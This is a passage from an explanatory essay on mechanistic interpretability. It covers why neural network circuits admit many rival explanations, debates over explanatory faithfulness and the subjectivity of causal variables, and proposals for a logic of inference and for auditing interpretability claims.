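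One neuron can have more than one label. In a simple invented case, a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. Someone who counts every output above 0.5 as "on" will call it OR, while someone who uses a threshold of 1.5 will call it AND. The activations don't determine which threshold to use.

The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers used activation patching on the neurons assigned to each intermediate step and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested only the two algorithms in the table. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

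XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so it is unsurprising that many explanations fit the network. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one fit with the second. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

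Training a network on more logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. When a network has to use its neurons for more things, there may be fewer competing explanations of what those neurons do. Nobody knows whether this helps in a large language model, because nobody can list all of its circuits.

Some of the 85 circuits probably passed because the test was lenient. A subset of the network passes if it works on its own, regardless of what the excluded parts were doing. Wu and colleagues' method is stricter because it treats everything an explanation leaves out as a possible source of error. Méloux and colleagues suggest a similar requirement, that researchers give a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since a rival explanation might have just one more neuron.

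They also question whether explanations need to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Two formulations of classical mechanics, for example, give identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. Treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, also allows for several good candidates. But someone who wants to know which steps the network goes through gets a different answer from OR followed by NAND than from two separate checks.

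### Whether the choice of variables can be objective

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that there is a right explanation of a trained network's behaviour, which the network's internal structure already contains and researchers can extract. (Jaburi also worked on the proof study.) They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where it also goes through the same steps. If an explanation predicts activations s₁, s₂, … at successive layers and the network's real activations are x₁, x₂, …, the explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that each s closely matches the corresponding x over a stated range of inputs. They also require explanations to be falsifiable.

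This definition works well for the group networks, where the formulas of Wu and colleagues predict numbers that anyone can compare with the weights. It helps less with XOR, because an explanation in terms of OR and NAND predicts only ones and zeros. Someone must first decide which activations count as a one, and different choices of threshold produced many of the rival interpretations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people's concepts and purposes affect which explanation is best. An engineer who wants to steer a model may need less precision than one who has to guarantee its safety. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they still rely on human theory, because anyone who uses one has assumed that a network's concepts are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard interpretation as something people do from a point of view, but maintain that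 an explanation can match a network more or less closely.

A more sceptical position is that the choice of causal variables is unavoidably subjective. Someone has to choose the variables before testing whether one causes another, and the methods of causal inference can't be used to choose them. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued that the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would gain or lose the weight, and over how long. Likewise, whether an attention head makes a model truthful depends on what counts as truthful. Even with precise interventions, a person still has to judge whether the result means what the researcher thinks it does.

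Supporters of this position don't consider interpretability hopeless, but they want researchers to publish the exact wording of each variable's definition and the examples people checked to confirm that the variable meant what they intended. Someone who disagrees can then go through a hundred of the examples and propose a better definition. The statistician David Freedman offered John Snow's 1854 study of cholera in London as a model for this kind of work. Snow went door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water, and no statistical technique could have replaced what he learned.

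The group dispute gives each side some support. The variables had exact mathematical definitions, so nobody had to judge whether a particular shuffle belonged to a coset. But the teams still had to choose between cosets and matrices, and their data did not determine which to use. Once they had chosen, anyone running the programs on the same weights would get the same bounds. Variables such as truthfulness have no exact definitions, so the sceptics' advice about publishing the labelling procedure matters more for them. The tests would also be useless if researchers could use any mapping between activations and variables, however complicated, because they could then match any algorithm to any network.

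### A logic of inference

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a middle course in which researchers state which inference each piece of evidence supports, rather than look for a single test of a good explanation. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measure it. They then separate several questions that researchers often merge, including whether the network uses the information found in it, what operation a component performs, and how the components work together.

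These distinctions closely fit the dispute over the group networks, although they were made without reference to those networks. Recovering ρ(xy) from the activations showed that it was present, and ablating it showed that the network used it. Neither result showed that the neurons had calculated it by multiplying matrices. Stander and colleagues gave a convincing account of individual neurons but a less complete one of how they combine.

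Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that provides an example of evidence about organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in part of its motor cortex are active on both sides of the brain in preparation. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The difference suggests that either side can maintain the preparation and restore it in the other, which recordings from individual neurons would not have revealed.

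Hu and colleagues also recommend checking which parts of an explanation stay the same across networks. Chughtai and colleagues had done this by training 50 S₅ networks from different random starting points, and found that the representations used varied between networks. Wu and colleagues' comparison of 100 networks was more revealing because it identified the networks that their own explanation didn't fit. The proposed logic helps researchers see which question is still open, but not how much evidence is enough to answer it.

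### Auditing the claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, June 2026) opens with the group dispute as an example of what can go wrong. Both 2023 papers passed peer review and looked credible, so a hospital or regulator would have had no obvious way to choose between them. The paper proposes a three-part system that would continue after peer review.

The first is a public platform for results and criticisms that don't fit into papers, such as failed replications and small follow-up experiments. Researchers already share these in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where other people may never find them. The platform would keep them together and let anyone add to them at any time.

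Experts would then turn the practices that prove useful into protocols for auditors. Lan and colleagues give early examples, such as running a method on a baseline where it should fail and repeating activation patching with several sets of prompts. They want the requirements to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that meeting them doesn't prove a study correct. Since 2001, biologists have had a comparable standard that specifies what a report on a microarray experiment (a way of measuring the activity of many genes at once) must include for others to interpret it.

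The third part would track the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims that each claim depends on. In the group dispute, for example, it could have linked the coset reading to the interventions that supported it. After Wu and colleagues got similar results from the clock networks, anyone relying on the coset reading would have seen that the interventions now supported it less strongly, but that the measurements of the neurons were unaffected.

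A rule requiring ablations would not have helped in this dispute, because both teams had done them. The advice to use a baseline might have helped, since the clock networks served as one, but somebody would have had to think of a group without suitable subgroups. The system is still only a proposal. It would make mistaken interpretations easier to find and correct if enough researchers spent time checking other people's work, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much less useful without active participation.
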